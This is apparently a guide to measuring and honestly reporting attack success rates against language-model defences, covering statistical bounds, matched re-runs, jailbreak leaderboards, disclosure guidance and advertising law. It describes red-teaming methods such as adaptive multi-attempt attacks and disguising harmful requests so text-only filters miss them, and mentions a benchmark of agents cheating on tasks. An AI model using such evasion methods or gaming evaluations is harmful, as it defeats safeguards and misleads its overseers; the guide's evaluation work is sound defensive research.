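A test with no successes gives a rate of 0%, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each of $n$ independent trials succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

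$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. (The 2.9% given earlier for this test is the upper end of a more cautious two-sided Wilson interval.) If the 129 scenarios were variations on 30 situations, and all variations of a situation always had the same outcome, the bound would be about 10%. The result also applies only with the safeguards on. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), these included a classifier that reviewed risky actions before the agent carried them out.

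To support a claim that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent scenarios with no successful attack. For a claim of less than 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. Running the same 129 scenarios ten times doesn't produce 1,290 independent trials, because an attack that fails once in a scenario will often fail there again.

A product with no failures isn't necessarily more secure than one with a few. Suppose one product fails in none of 129 scenarios and a rival fails in two of them. If the products were equally secure, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either one, so both would occur in the same product half the time. The rival would have to fail in at least six scenarios before the difference was significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

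### When nobody can re-run the baseline

A published defence may be closed, withdrawn or too expensive to test. If a closed defence is on sale, the developer can usually still attack it from outside, but can't test the underlying model without its filters. The vendor may also change the defence without notice. Testing both systems in the same period, and running each attack goal on both before moving to the next, stops such a change from affecting only one system's results.

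If cost is the problem, the developer can test both defences on a random sample of the goals, chosen before anyone sees results. With 100 unrelated goals and the same pattern of results as in the invented comparison, the interval would be 3.6 to 20.4 points. With 50, it would be 0.1 to 23.9 points, which barely excludes zero. Choosing the hardest goals instead would measure how the defences handle difficult cases, not the full set, as with the 40 AgentDojo cases that He and colleagues used as a stress test.

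If a system has been withdrawn, the developer has fewer options. Its successor may have the same name but is a different system. The developer could rebuild the defence from its description, but should then call it a reimplementation and report how close its result came to the published figure.

A developer who can't run the baseline can still run their own defence under the published conditions. In the invented comparison, they would compare the new defence's 15.0% with the published 22.0%. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 13.2. This is much better than comparing 4.0% with 22.0%, but it relies on the developer's harness being equivalent to the other team's. The reproduction came out five points above the published figure. A difference of that size in the other direction would remove most of the seven-point lead, and the developer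 couldn't detect it without running the baseline.

Anyone who re-ran the baseline can use the same comparison to answer a sceptic who thinks they ran it badly. The new defence's 15.0% is below both the 27.0% from the re-run and the 22.0% that the other team reported.

### Independent rankings

A developer can also look for a third party that has tested both systems in the same way. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a leaderboard of how well four leading models' safeguards resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It ran them on each model in five areas of serious harm, including biological and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

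| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The differences are too large to be luck, and the models faced the same attacks, so this is good evidence about how they rank against known techniques. Since 1,000 of the attacks were random combinations, the 3/n rule applies well, and up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for either of the two models with zeros. An expert would also do better than random search, as the results for Grok and Gemini show.

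FAR.AI left more complex dynamic attacks out of this version, so the leaderboard doesn't show how the models would perform against an adaptive attacker. It also doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers would be to a real attacker, and its cost figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. A developer can't place a 4% attack success rate from another benchmark on this leaderboard, because that rate is the share of goals met, and the leaderboard reports the number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one.

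Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is broader. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports so far. Many of the attacks come from the company's public competitions. In the most recent one, 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time.

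Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But outsiders then can't re-run the test or check the goals. The number of attempts allowed also varies between benchmarks. The tracker reports the chance of a break within one attempt for chemical and biological misuse, while its prompt injection rates are measured with 15 attacks allowed.

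Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan, which says it pays for the public tests itself, also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The company has a written conflict-of-interest policy, which matters more because some test items are private. Faisal's article also shows how easily a rate's meaning can change when it is reported secondhand. It describes an Nvidia model as "attacked successfully in 94.3% of 15 attempts", but 94.3% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts, a success rate of only about 17% per attempt could produce that figure.

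### Can a tracker's 2.3% be set beside a developer's 2.0%?

iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the tracker's best prompt injection result, 2.3% within 15 attacks. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Both figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and putting them side by side would suggest that Opus 5 is slightly harder to attack.

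The benchmark probably changed between the two tests. The tracker's changelog includes an "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0", and new versions usually have different attacks. According to TechFeed, the version Anthropic used had replaced an earlier benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it. If Gray Swan made the new version harder for the same reason, 2.3% on it could be a better result than 2.0% on the version Anthropic used.

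The 15 attempts may not be the same in both tests either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tracker's measure as the chance of compromise across 15 different attacks, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether its 15 attempts repeated one attack. The two tests may also have used different model settings and safeguards.

Even if the tests were identical, a gap of 0.3 points would probably mean little. On the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark, which measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An interval around 2.3% would include 2.0% even if it were only a fifth as wide.

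The two rates can't be used to rank the models because they come from different tests. Anthropic's 2.0% can be compared with the 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, which *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from the same comparison. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% can be compared with the tracker's figures for Claude models, which iAfrica describes as close behind the two leading Gemini models. The tracker therefore places Gemini ahead of Claude, while comparing 2.0% with 2.3% would suggest the reverse.

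## What must be disclosed and who sets the rules

A developer who publishes the result of a matched re-run has to decide which details to publish with it. Government institutes and researchers have written voluntary guidance on this. Some benchmark owners set terms for using their benchmark's name. Advertising law applies when a company uses a result to sell something, whichever benchmark it ran.

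### The NIST draft

On 30 January 2026, NIST published an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the guide's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version.

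The NIST centre that wrote the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, on which the centre asked for comments in November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task.

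NIST describes adoption of its draft as voluntary, so DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language cybersecurity blog, is wrong to say in its headline that NIST "imposes" its first security standards. A developer can follow the draft and say so, but can't claim that NIST has approved the result.

According to DCOD, the draft covers settings that evaluators should document, such as temperature and reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers). Evaluators can also give each agent a fixed budget, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, so that no system wins just by using more computing power. In a security test, the attacker needs a fixed budget too.

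In comments to NIST, Princeton researchers quoted the draft's introduction, which says that the document "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They urged NIST to widen the scope in the final version.

### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its first guide, *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published on 23 July 2026.

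Much of what the network asks evaluators to report would help someone comparing attack success rates. It asks them to record the model's version and provider, because two providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Evaluators should also document the number of trials per item and the rule for combining them. They should say whether safeguards were on or off, check any automated judge against human verdicts, and report uncertainty.

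The network says that evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Security testers have a similar reason to adapt their attacks to each defence.

The network explicitly excludes tests of agents, the interpretation of results, and safeguard and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An evaluator can therefore follow the whole guide without recording whether the attacker knew about the defence, could adapt to it or had the same budget against both systems.

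A developer who wants a low attack success rate also has no incentive to find good attacks, which would raise it. In a capability test, by contrast, wanting a high score gives the developer a reason to find good prompts and settings. Guidance on getting the best out of a model doesn't fix this, because it applies to the system under test and not to the attacker.

The network's advice on splitting benchmark items needs adjusting for a small security benchmark. Evaluators should tune their settings on different items from those in the final test, and the network suggests, as a rule of thumb, starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With 300 goals, that leaves 60 to 90 for the final test. If the matched re-run had produced the same pattern of results on only 60 goals, the 95% interval for the 12-point difference would be 1.1 to 22.9 points, instead of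 7.1 to 16.9. Developers who can find or write other goals for tuning can keep all 300 for the final test.

### Canada's principles and EvalCards

The Canadian government department ISED published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of the same network. Its principles are broader, as they aren't limited to automated tests, and they cover jailbreaks. Under these principles, evaluators should say what use the test represents, such as a single trial or a user asking for the same thing in hundreds of ways, and disclose their relationship with the system's developer.

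ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the intervals overlap.

However, luck can be an unlikely explanation for a difference even when the intervals overlap. Suppose the rival answers 91 of the same 100 questions, with an interval of about 84% to 95%, which still overlaps the first model's. If the rival got all 83 of the first model's questions right and eight more, the two models differed on only those eight questions. In a two-sided test, equally good models would have a probability of under 1% of producing a split that uneven. Anyone publishing a comparison should therefore give an interval for the difference itself.

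Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, suggest a much shorter format. An EvalCard lists the input and output types tested, the languages, and the capability and safety benchmarks, with the metric and score for each. Dhar and colleagues want the cards to be easy to write, easy to understand and hard to miss, so they recommend putting them wherever people find the model, such as its download page.

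These are the details that each set of recommendations covers:

| Detail | Network | ISED | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Document and justify it | Report it | No field |
| Several attempts per item | Report the number and how they are combined | Say whether the test represents one trial or many | Only through the metric's name |
| Judge | Check it against human verdicts | Report its version and instructions, and how far people checked it | No field |
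| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Report intervals in almost all cases | No field |
| Evaluator's interests | Not covered | Disclose the relationship with the developer | No field |

None of them mentions the output-length limit, though both the network and ISED ask for all the settings that matter. A developer could add the missing details in an EvalCard's free-text footnotes.

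A short card can leave out important details. Dhar and colleagues' example card for OLMo 2, an open-weight model, gives a single safety score of 80.6. It lists the metric as "N.A", and a footnote explains that the score combines six datasets. A reader can't tell from the card what 80.6 measures or on which dataset the model did worst. For a security comparison, the format's best feature is that it puts information about a score next to the score.

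### MLPerf's rules for comparisons

Some benchmark owners set terms that users may have to follow. MLCommons, an industry association, owns MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its rules for publishing MLPerf results, as of November 2025, are in the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. MLCommons can change them at any time, so anyone about to publish should read the current version.

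A company may compare an MLPerf result only with other MLPerf results. The results must come from the same benchmark and scenario, and from versions that MLCommons lists as compatible.

If the two results differ in certain other ways, the company has to name the differences in the main text, table or figure, not only in a footnote. These differences include the division (how freely the company could change the benchmark's model), the number of chips and whether MLCommons reviewed the result.

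A company that hasn't had its result reviewed must put the word "unverified" next to every score and add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." Only members and test partners can submit results for review. Companies that don't submit their results must also wait to publish them until two weeks after MLCommons publishes the official results for that version of the benchmark.

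MLCommons gives a model sentence in which an invented company reports a score of 0.6 with eight chips, "faster than" a competitor's 7.2 with 16. The faster system had fewer chips, which strengthens the claim. If the chip counts were reversed, the extra chips might explain the result. The rules would still allow the comparison as long as the company stated both counts, so following them doesn't guarantee that a comparison is informative.

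Similar rules for a security benchmark would prevent the most misleading version of the claim in the invented comparison. The developer could not print "4.0% against 22.0%" without saying alongside it that one attacker had a single static attempt and the other had up to ten adaptive ones. If the benchmark's owner treated these as different scenarios, the developer could not print the comparison at all.

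Anyone can report a violation to MLCommons. The violator then has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons may ask for a correction, criticise the violator publicly or refuse its future submissions. These penalties matter most to companies that want official results. Because the rules rest largely on trademarks, it is less clear how far they can stop anyone else from making a true statement about a result.

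### Why AILuminate bans unofficial results

MLCommons has stricter terms for AILuminate, its benchmark of how safely chat models respond to hazardous requests. AILuminate has more than 24,000 test prompts per language. Developers can use a demonstration set and two practice tests, but only MLCommons runs the official test. Under the *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, as they stood in November 2025, publishing any unofficial result is "strictly prohibited", but the owner of a tested system may share practice results privately if it labels them as unofficial.

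A company may state an official grade, such as "Very Good", with the system, language, benchmark version and date. It may compare the grade only with other official grades for the same version and language.

This control makes sense because a developer can run a practice test many times and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 300 goals, and attacks truly succeed 5% of the time against every version. If chance affects each test independently, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will typically be a little under 3%. A developer who reported only that rate would be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist. An official test by an outside body makes this harder, and using the same evaluator for everyone also removes differences between judges.

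But the ban also covers people with no product to sell. A researcher who runs the practice test and finds that the evaluator misreads a common kind of refusal couldn't publish the results that show it. A buyer couldn't publish a poor result for a system with no official grade. The guidelines make no exception for research or criticism. An official grade also contains less information than an attack success rate with an interval, so outsiders may have little evidence for questioning it.

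Keeping prompts secret helps stop developers from training on them, but this is a stronger reason to withhold test material than to withhold scores, which don't reveal the prompts. MLPerf lets outsiders publish results with an "unverified" label, so that readers won't mistake a practice result for an official one. Labelling seems the better rule for security benchmarks, because independent testers have repeatedly found weaknesses that a defence's developers missed. The rule would also need to require developers to report how many versions and runs they tried.

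### US law on advertising claims

Most security benchmarks have no owner who polices comparisons, but companies that use benchmark results in advertising must still follow the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), the FTC says advertisers need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they publish them.

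How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If the claim is that attacks rarely succeed against an agent that can move money, the possible harm and the experts' expectations are both reasons to require more evidence.

When an advertiser claims to have a particular kind of evidence, with a phrase such as "tests prove", the FTC applies a stricter standard and requires the advertiser to have at least that evidence. Suppose the developer in the invented comparison advertises that "tests prove 82% fewer successful attacks", based on 4.0% against 22.0%. The developer has two test results, but no test that compares the systems under the same conditions.

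A matched re-run done a month later wouldn't give the original advertisement a reasonable basis, though the FTC can consider later evidence when it decides whether to pursue a case. In this example, the re-run wouldn't support the advertised figure anyway, because it gave 15.0% against 27.0%, a reduction of 44%.

Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. They normally have to prove that a claim is false. But when an advertisement says that tests prove the claim, a competitor only has to show that the tests don't prove it, as a federal appeals court explained in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a case about motor oil. A rival could try that argument against the 82% claim by pointing out the difference in attempts, without running any attacks itself.

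### Two FTC cases about AI products

In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its anti-spoofing technology stopped people from tricking the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claims of high accuracy and freedom from racial and gender bias. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make claims about accuracy or spoofing without competent and reliable testing. Its anti-spoofing claim is similar to a claim that a defended language model resists attacks, because spoofing is also an attack on an AI system.

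The FTC's 2025 case against Workado was about test conditions. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. Workado settled, and the settlement order requires it to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims about how well such products work.

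A rate measured on one kind of material may therefore be a poor basis for a claim about another. A developer who tests a defence on banking tasks and advertises protection "for all agents" would have a similar problem. But both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or what testing would have been enough, and the orders bind only those two companies.

### EU law on comparisons with competitors

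The European Union has specific rules for comparative advertising, which is any advertising that identifies a competitor or its products, even by implication. Under Directive 2006/114/EC, which member states apply through their own laws, such advertising is allowed only if it meets a list of conditions. These are the ones that matter most here, with the questions they raise for a security comparison:

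| Condition | Question about the comparison |
|---|---|
| It isn't misleading | Does the advertisement hide a difference in attempts, judge or attacker? |
| The products meet the same needs or serve the same purpose | Is one a complete product and the other a model without safeguards? |
| It objectively compares material, relevant, verifiable and representative features | Can others check the rates, and do the goals reflect attacks that buyers face? |
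| It doesn't discredit or denigrate the competitor | Does the advertisement go beyond the measured difference? |

Courts and authorities must be able to ask an advertiser for evidence of a factual claim. They may treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser provides no evidence or the evidence isn't good enough.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with unequal conditions in *Carrefour v ITM* (2017). Carrefour had compared prices at its own large hypermarkets with prices at a rival's smaller supermarkets, although both companies ran shops of both sizes. The court held that such a comparison could mislead if the difference in size and type of shop affected the prices, unless the advertisement itself made the difference clear. Comparing a defended system attacked once per goal with a rival attacked ten times per goal seems similar, since the number of attempts affects the result.

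Under *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt* (2006), an advertiser can make a verifiable comparison without printing every detail, but it must tell its audience where and how they can easily check it. That could be hard if the benchmark's goals are private or the advertiser has good reasons not to publish the attacks.

### What the law leaves open

A claim that one system is harder to attack than another is a factual claim if readers would think a test could check it. In the United States, a company must have evidence for such a claim before advertising it. In the EU, a comparison with a named competitor must be objective and verifiable.

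The two FTC cases and two EU judgments were not about attack success rates, and there doesn't appear to be a leading decision that was. It is therefore uncertain whether a regulator would insist on a matched re-run or accept two published figures with the differences clearly stated. It is also uncertain whether a court would accept a fixed public benchmark as representative of security against real attackers, who adapt.

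The rules also depend on the type of publication. The EU definition of advertising covers statements made to promote the supply of goods or services, which could include a company's blog post or a technical report that its sales staff send to buyers. A university researcher's paper is less likely to count. US courts have also been reluctant to treat conclusions in scientific articles as false advertising when researchers genuinely disagree about them. Different rules may apply when a developer copies a sentence from a paper into an advertisement.

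The EU also has rules for safety tests outside advertising. The network points out that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers how developers assess the risks of their models, so a test that satisfies it doesn't automatically support a claim about a competitor.

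### A disclosure record for the matched re-run

No single set of rules covers everything, so the developer can combine them in a one-page record published beside the result. The record needs the settings and uncertainty that the network and ISED ask for, the differences that MLCommons would want in the main text, and a description of the attacker, which most of the guidance leaves out.

A public report can state how many attempts an attacker had and what they knew, but it doesn't need to include the attacks themselves. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the system. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the system's developers.

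If the developer didn't measure something, the record should say so instead of leaving the field out. Here is a record for the invented re-run, with a few further invented details, including the utility figures and the undefended result:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new defence let attackers meet fewer goals than the published defence on the same model? |
| System | The model version from the published test, on the developer's own servers. Tested with no defence, with the published defence and with the new defence. No other safeguards. |
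| Benchmark version | Version 2.1, as in the published test |
| Goals | All 300, none used for tuning |
| Attempts | Up to 10 per goal, stopping at the first success |
| Judge | The benchmark's own, same version and instructions for all systems. Error rates for each defence not measured. |
| Temperature | 1.0 |
| Length limit | 4,096 tokens. No answer reached it. |
| Attacker | An outside team, paid the same for each system. Adaptive, with full descriptions of both defences but no access to the model's weights. Same maximum budget for each system. |
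| Goals met | No defence: 216 (72.0%). Published defence: 81 (27.0%). New defence: 45 (15.0%). |
| Utility without an attack | Of 200 legitimate tasks, the system completed 164 (82%) with no defence, 158 (79%) with the published defence and 152 (76%) with the new one. |
| Utility under attack | On the first attempt at each goal, the system completed the user's task in 150 of 300 runs (50%) with no defence, 195 (65%) with the published defence and 204 (68%) with the new one. |
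| Uncertainty | The new defence's rate was 12.0 points lower, with a paired 95% interval of 7.1 to 16.9 points if the goals are unrelated. One full run per system, so variation between complete runs not measured. |
| Known differences | The other team reported 22.0% for the published defence, five points below this re-run, and the cause is unknown. The new defence's developer knows its settings better than those of the published one. Attackers met 12 goals only against the new defence. |
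| Interests | The new defence's developer paid for the test and sells the defence. |
| Withheld | Attack texts and full responses. Both defences' developers and government testing institutes can request them. |

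## Wording the claim

In the invented comparison, the developer's original test gave an attack success rate of 4.0%. The matched re-run gave 15.0% for the new defence and 27.0% for the published one. These results support some claims about the system but not others.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Our system scored 4.0% under these conditions | One test, counted correctly, with its conditions stated |
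| 2. The defence lowered our own system's rate | The same test with and without the defence |
| 3. Another team published a different figure under different conditions | The published figure and a list of the differences |
| 4. Our system had a lower rate than the published defence | A matched re-run |
| 5. Our system is more secure | A matched re-run, plus evidence about attacks, harms and uses outside the benchmark |

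Claims 1 and 2 are only about the developer's own system. Claim 3 mentions another system without ranking it, claim 4 ranks the two in one test, and claim 5 extends the ranking to real use.

For claim 1, the developer could write:

> "A static attack with one attempt per goal met 12 of the benchmark's 300 goals (4.0%) against our defended system. We ran the model at temperature 0 with a 512-token limit and scored the responses with our own judge."

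The conditions belong next to the figure, because people copy figures without their footnotes. If there is room for only one condition, it should be the single static attempt, which made the test easier to pass than the published test.

Claim 2 has to be a template, because the developer's original test didn't include an undefended run:

> "On [number] goals, the attack success rate was [__]% without our defence and [__]% with it. The model, settings, judge and attacker's budget were the same. With no attack, the system completed [__]% of legitimate tasks without the defence and [__]% with it."

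The developer can't fill in the blanks using the 4.0%, because that figure might come from a model that already resisted nearly every attack. The later re-run included an undefended system, so the developer could take all four percentages from that run's record.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn from an undefended run. When a filter screens a model's requests, some refusals come from the filter and others from the model. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests in a form that text-only filters can't read. One model's responses included 91 refusals with a text-only filter and 100 with a filter that could read the requests. These counts make the filters look almost equally good, but the text-only filter blocked none of the requests and the other blocked 99.

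Attacks using these requests succeeded 60% of the time against a different model, Pixtral-12B, when it had no filter. The rate was 59% with one text-only filter, 61% with another, and 2% with the filter that could read the requests.

The harness must also give the defence only what it would receive in real use. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a text filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests. When the harness gave the filter the original requests, which no deployed filter would see, it blocked 98, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. The researchers found the same structural flaw in four other sets of published evaluation code, so a developer who reuses someone else's harness could unknowingly make the same mistake.

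For claim 3, the developer could write:

> "Another team reported 22.0% for [system] on the same 300 goals. Their attacker could adapt and had up to ten attempts per goal, and they used a different temperature, length limit and judge. The two figures don't show which system is harder to attack."

Chouldechova and colleagues reported their 83% for repeated plain requests alongside another team's 88% for a jailbreak. They wrote that they "cannot directly compare this result" because the judges differed, but added that they expected the judges to agree on most responses, so readers could tell roughly how much the difference mattered.

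Medical researchers use similar wording when a study has no control group. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* compares its results with published rates, but says that "these contextual comparisons are not direct comparative effectiveness estimates". After writing a sentence like that, the developer shouldn't show 4.0% and 22.0% as neighbouring bars, because most readers would take the chart as a ranking.

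The matched re-run supports claim 4:

> "We tested our defence and [published defence] on the same model, with the same 300 goals, settings and judge. An outside team had up to ten adaptive attempts per goal. They met 45 goals (15.0%) against our defence and 81 (27.0%) against [published defence]. The difference is 12.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.1 to 16.9, assuming the goals are unrelated."

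The past tense matters because "had a lower rate" describes a test, while "has a lower rate" suggests that the result will hold for later versions and other attackers.

Claim 5 requires a judgement about which attacks matter, how much harm each would do and how much lost utility is acceptable. The developer would need evidence that the ranking holds for other goals and other attackers, and that the new defence's remaining failures aren't the most harmful ones. The re-run can't provide all of this. Attackers met 12 goals only against the new defence, and nobody has assessed how serious those are. This is about as far as the developer can go:

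> "We think our defence is the better choice against attacks like those in this benchmark, because attackers met fewer goals against it in our re-run. We haven't tested other kinds of attack. When not under attack, the system completed 76% of legitimate tasks with our defence and 79% with [published defence]."

### When an unmatched comparison can support a ranking

A developer can sometimes rank two systems without re-running the baseline. Every known difference must have made the developer's own test at least as hard to pass, and the developer's rate must still be lower. Under the published conditions, the new system's rate would then have been the same or lower still:

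$$A_{\text{new, published conditions}} \;\le\; A_{\text{new, developer's conditions}} \;<\; A_{\text{baseline, published conditions}}$$

Medicine has a similar rule in GRADE, a system for rating how far a body of medical evidence can be trusted. GRADE normally gives studies without random assignment a low rating. According to *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of such systems, it allows a higher rating "if all plausible residual biases would diminish the observed effect".

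The developer has to check the differences one at a time:

| Difference | Does it have a dependable direction? | Original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Yes. Adding attempts can't lower a within-K rate. | 1 against up to 10, so the developer's test was easier |
| Attacker | Yes, if one attacker can do everything the other can, and does | Static against adaptive, so the developer's test was easier |
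| Temperature | No. A higher temperature helps the attacker on some goals and the defender on others. | Unknown |
| Length limit | No. Longer answers can reveal harmful content or a late refusal. | Unknown |
| Judge | No. Either judge may count more successes, depending on the attack. | Unknown |

The original 4.0% fails on every row, although one failure would be enough to rule it out. A difference that favours the developer can't be offset against one that doesn't, because nobody knows the size of either.

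A variant of the example would pass. Suppose the developer tests the new system with the other team's attack code, judge, temperature and length limit, but allows 20 attempts per goal instead of ten. The attacker meets 36 of the 300 goals, or 12.0%. The rate within the first ten attempts can't be higher, so it is also below the published 22.0%. The 12.0% and 22.0% rates differ by 10.0 points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 16.0 if the two results are treated as separate samples.

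Several other things have to match:

- the version of the benchmark and its list of goals
- the judge's version and instructions
- the attacker's access and knowledge of the defence
- the boundary of the system, since a complete product isn't comparable with a model that has no safeguards
- the way the attack uses its attempts, since a tool that divides its budget among several searches might spend its first ten attempts differently when it has 20

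Using the same code matters because "adaptive" covers attacks of very different strength. Twenty attempts by a weak attacker may be an easier test than ten by a strong one.

Unknown differences could still affect the result. When the developer re-ran the published defence in the main example, the rate came out five points above the published figure for no known reason. The developer should therefore say that nobody re-ran the baseline:

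> "Attackers met 12.0% of goals within 20 attempts against our system. The published rate for [system] is 22.0% within 10 attempts, with the same goals, attack, judge and settings. We did not re-run [system]."

If the harness recorded which attempt met each goal, the developer could count the goals met in the first ten attempts. The rule is more useful when a paper is vague about its attempt budget. If a paper mentions only "a few attempts", a rate within 20 attempts is probably a safe comparison on that point.

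### Four faulty sentences

| Faulty sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|
| "Our defence is state of the art." | "In our matched re-run, attackers met fewer goals against our defence than against [published defence], the only other defence we tested." |
| "Our defence blocks 96% of attacks." | "A static attack failed on 288 of 300 goals, with one attempt at each. We did not run this test without the defence." |
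| "Our system has 82% fewer attacks than the baseline." | "In our matched re-run, attackers met 45 of 300 goals against our defence and 81 against [published defence], a reduction of 44%." |
| "Our system has 0% attack success." | "No attack succeeded on any of 40 goals, with one attempt at each. The true rate for goals like these could be as high as 7%." |

"State of the art" implies that the defence beats every other one, including those the developer never tested. The claim also goes out of date as better defences appear. Even a defence at the top of a published table may be there by luck. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests in their comparisons.

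The claim that a defence "blocks 96% of attacks" comes from subtracting a 4.0% attack success rate from 100%, which credits the defence with every failed attack, whatever the reason it failed. One filter in Zhang and colleagues' study blocked 100% of a set of 100 harmful requests sent to Qwen3-VL-8B as ordinary text. But only three of those requests had succeeded without the filter, so it could lower the attack success rate by no more than three percentage points. The word "attacks" is also wrong whenever each goal gets several attempts, because the rate then counts goals rather than individual attempts.

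The 82% reduction compares 4.0% with 22.0%, two rates measured under different conditions. "Fewer attacks" also suggests that attackers tried less often, but the testers set the number of attempts. A reader might take "the baseline" to mean the developer's own system without its defence. A percentage reduction also does not show the starting rate, since a drop from 0.22% to 0.04% is an 82% reduction too.

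The corrected figure of 44% is itself uncertain. Only one of the two defences broke on 60 of the goals, and for paired results the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{45}{81}\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{60/(45\times 81)}} \approx 0.43 \text{ to } 0.71$$

The reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 57%, if the goals are unrelated.

Suppose the developer had reported "0% attack success" from a pilot test with 40 goals. If the goals are independent, the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate is 7.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of a trial that reports no side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In a security test, the equivalent questions are whether the judge would have recognised a success and how many attempts the attacker had.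 The developer can check the judge by giving it responses that people have already identified as successful attacks.

### Objections to strict wording

Readers will compare 4.0% with 22.0% whatever the developer writes, and leaving out the published figure wouldn't prevent this, since anyone can look it up. But readers who see the differences in test conditions beside the figures can at least discount the gap. The developer can also offer a better comparison, even without re-running the baseline, by reporting the 15.0% that the new defence scored under the published conditions.

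Cost is a more serious objection. A matched re-run with an adaptive attacker can take many agent runs, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a university group. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that claims about defences are already harder to validate than claims about attacks, and more likely to be overturned later. A defence paper has to show that a method withstands every attack tested, while an attack paper needs a convincing break. Stricter rules add to the burden on defence papers and could discourage useful work.

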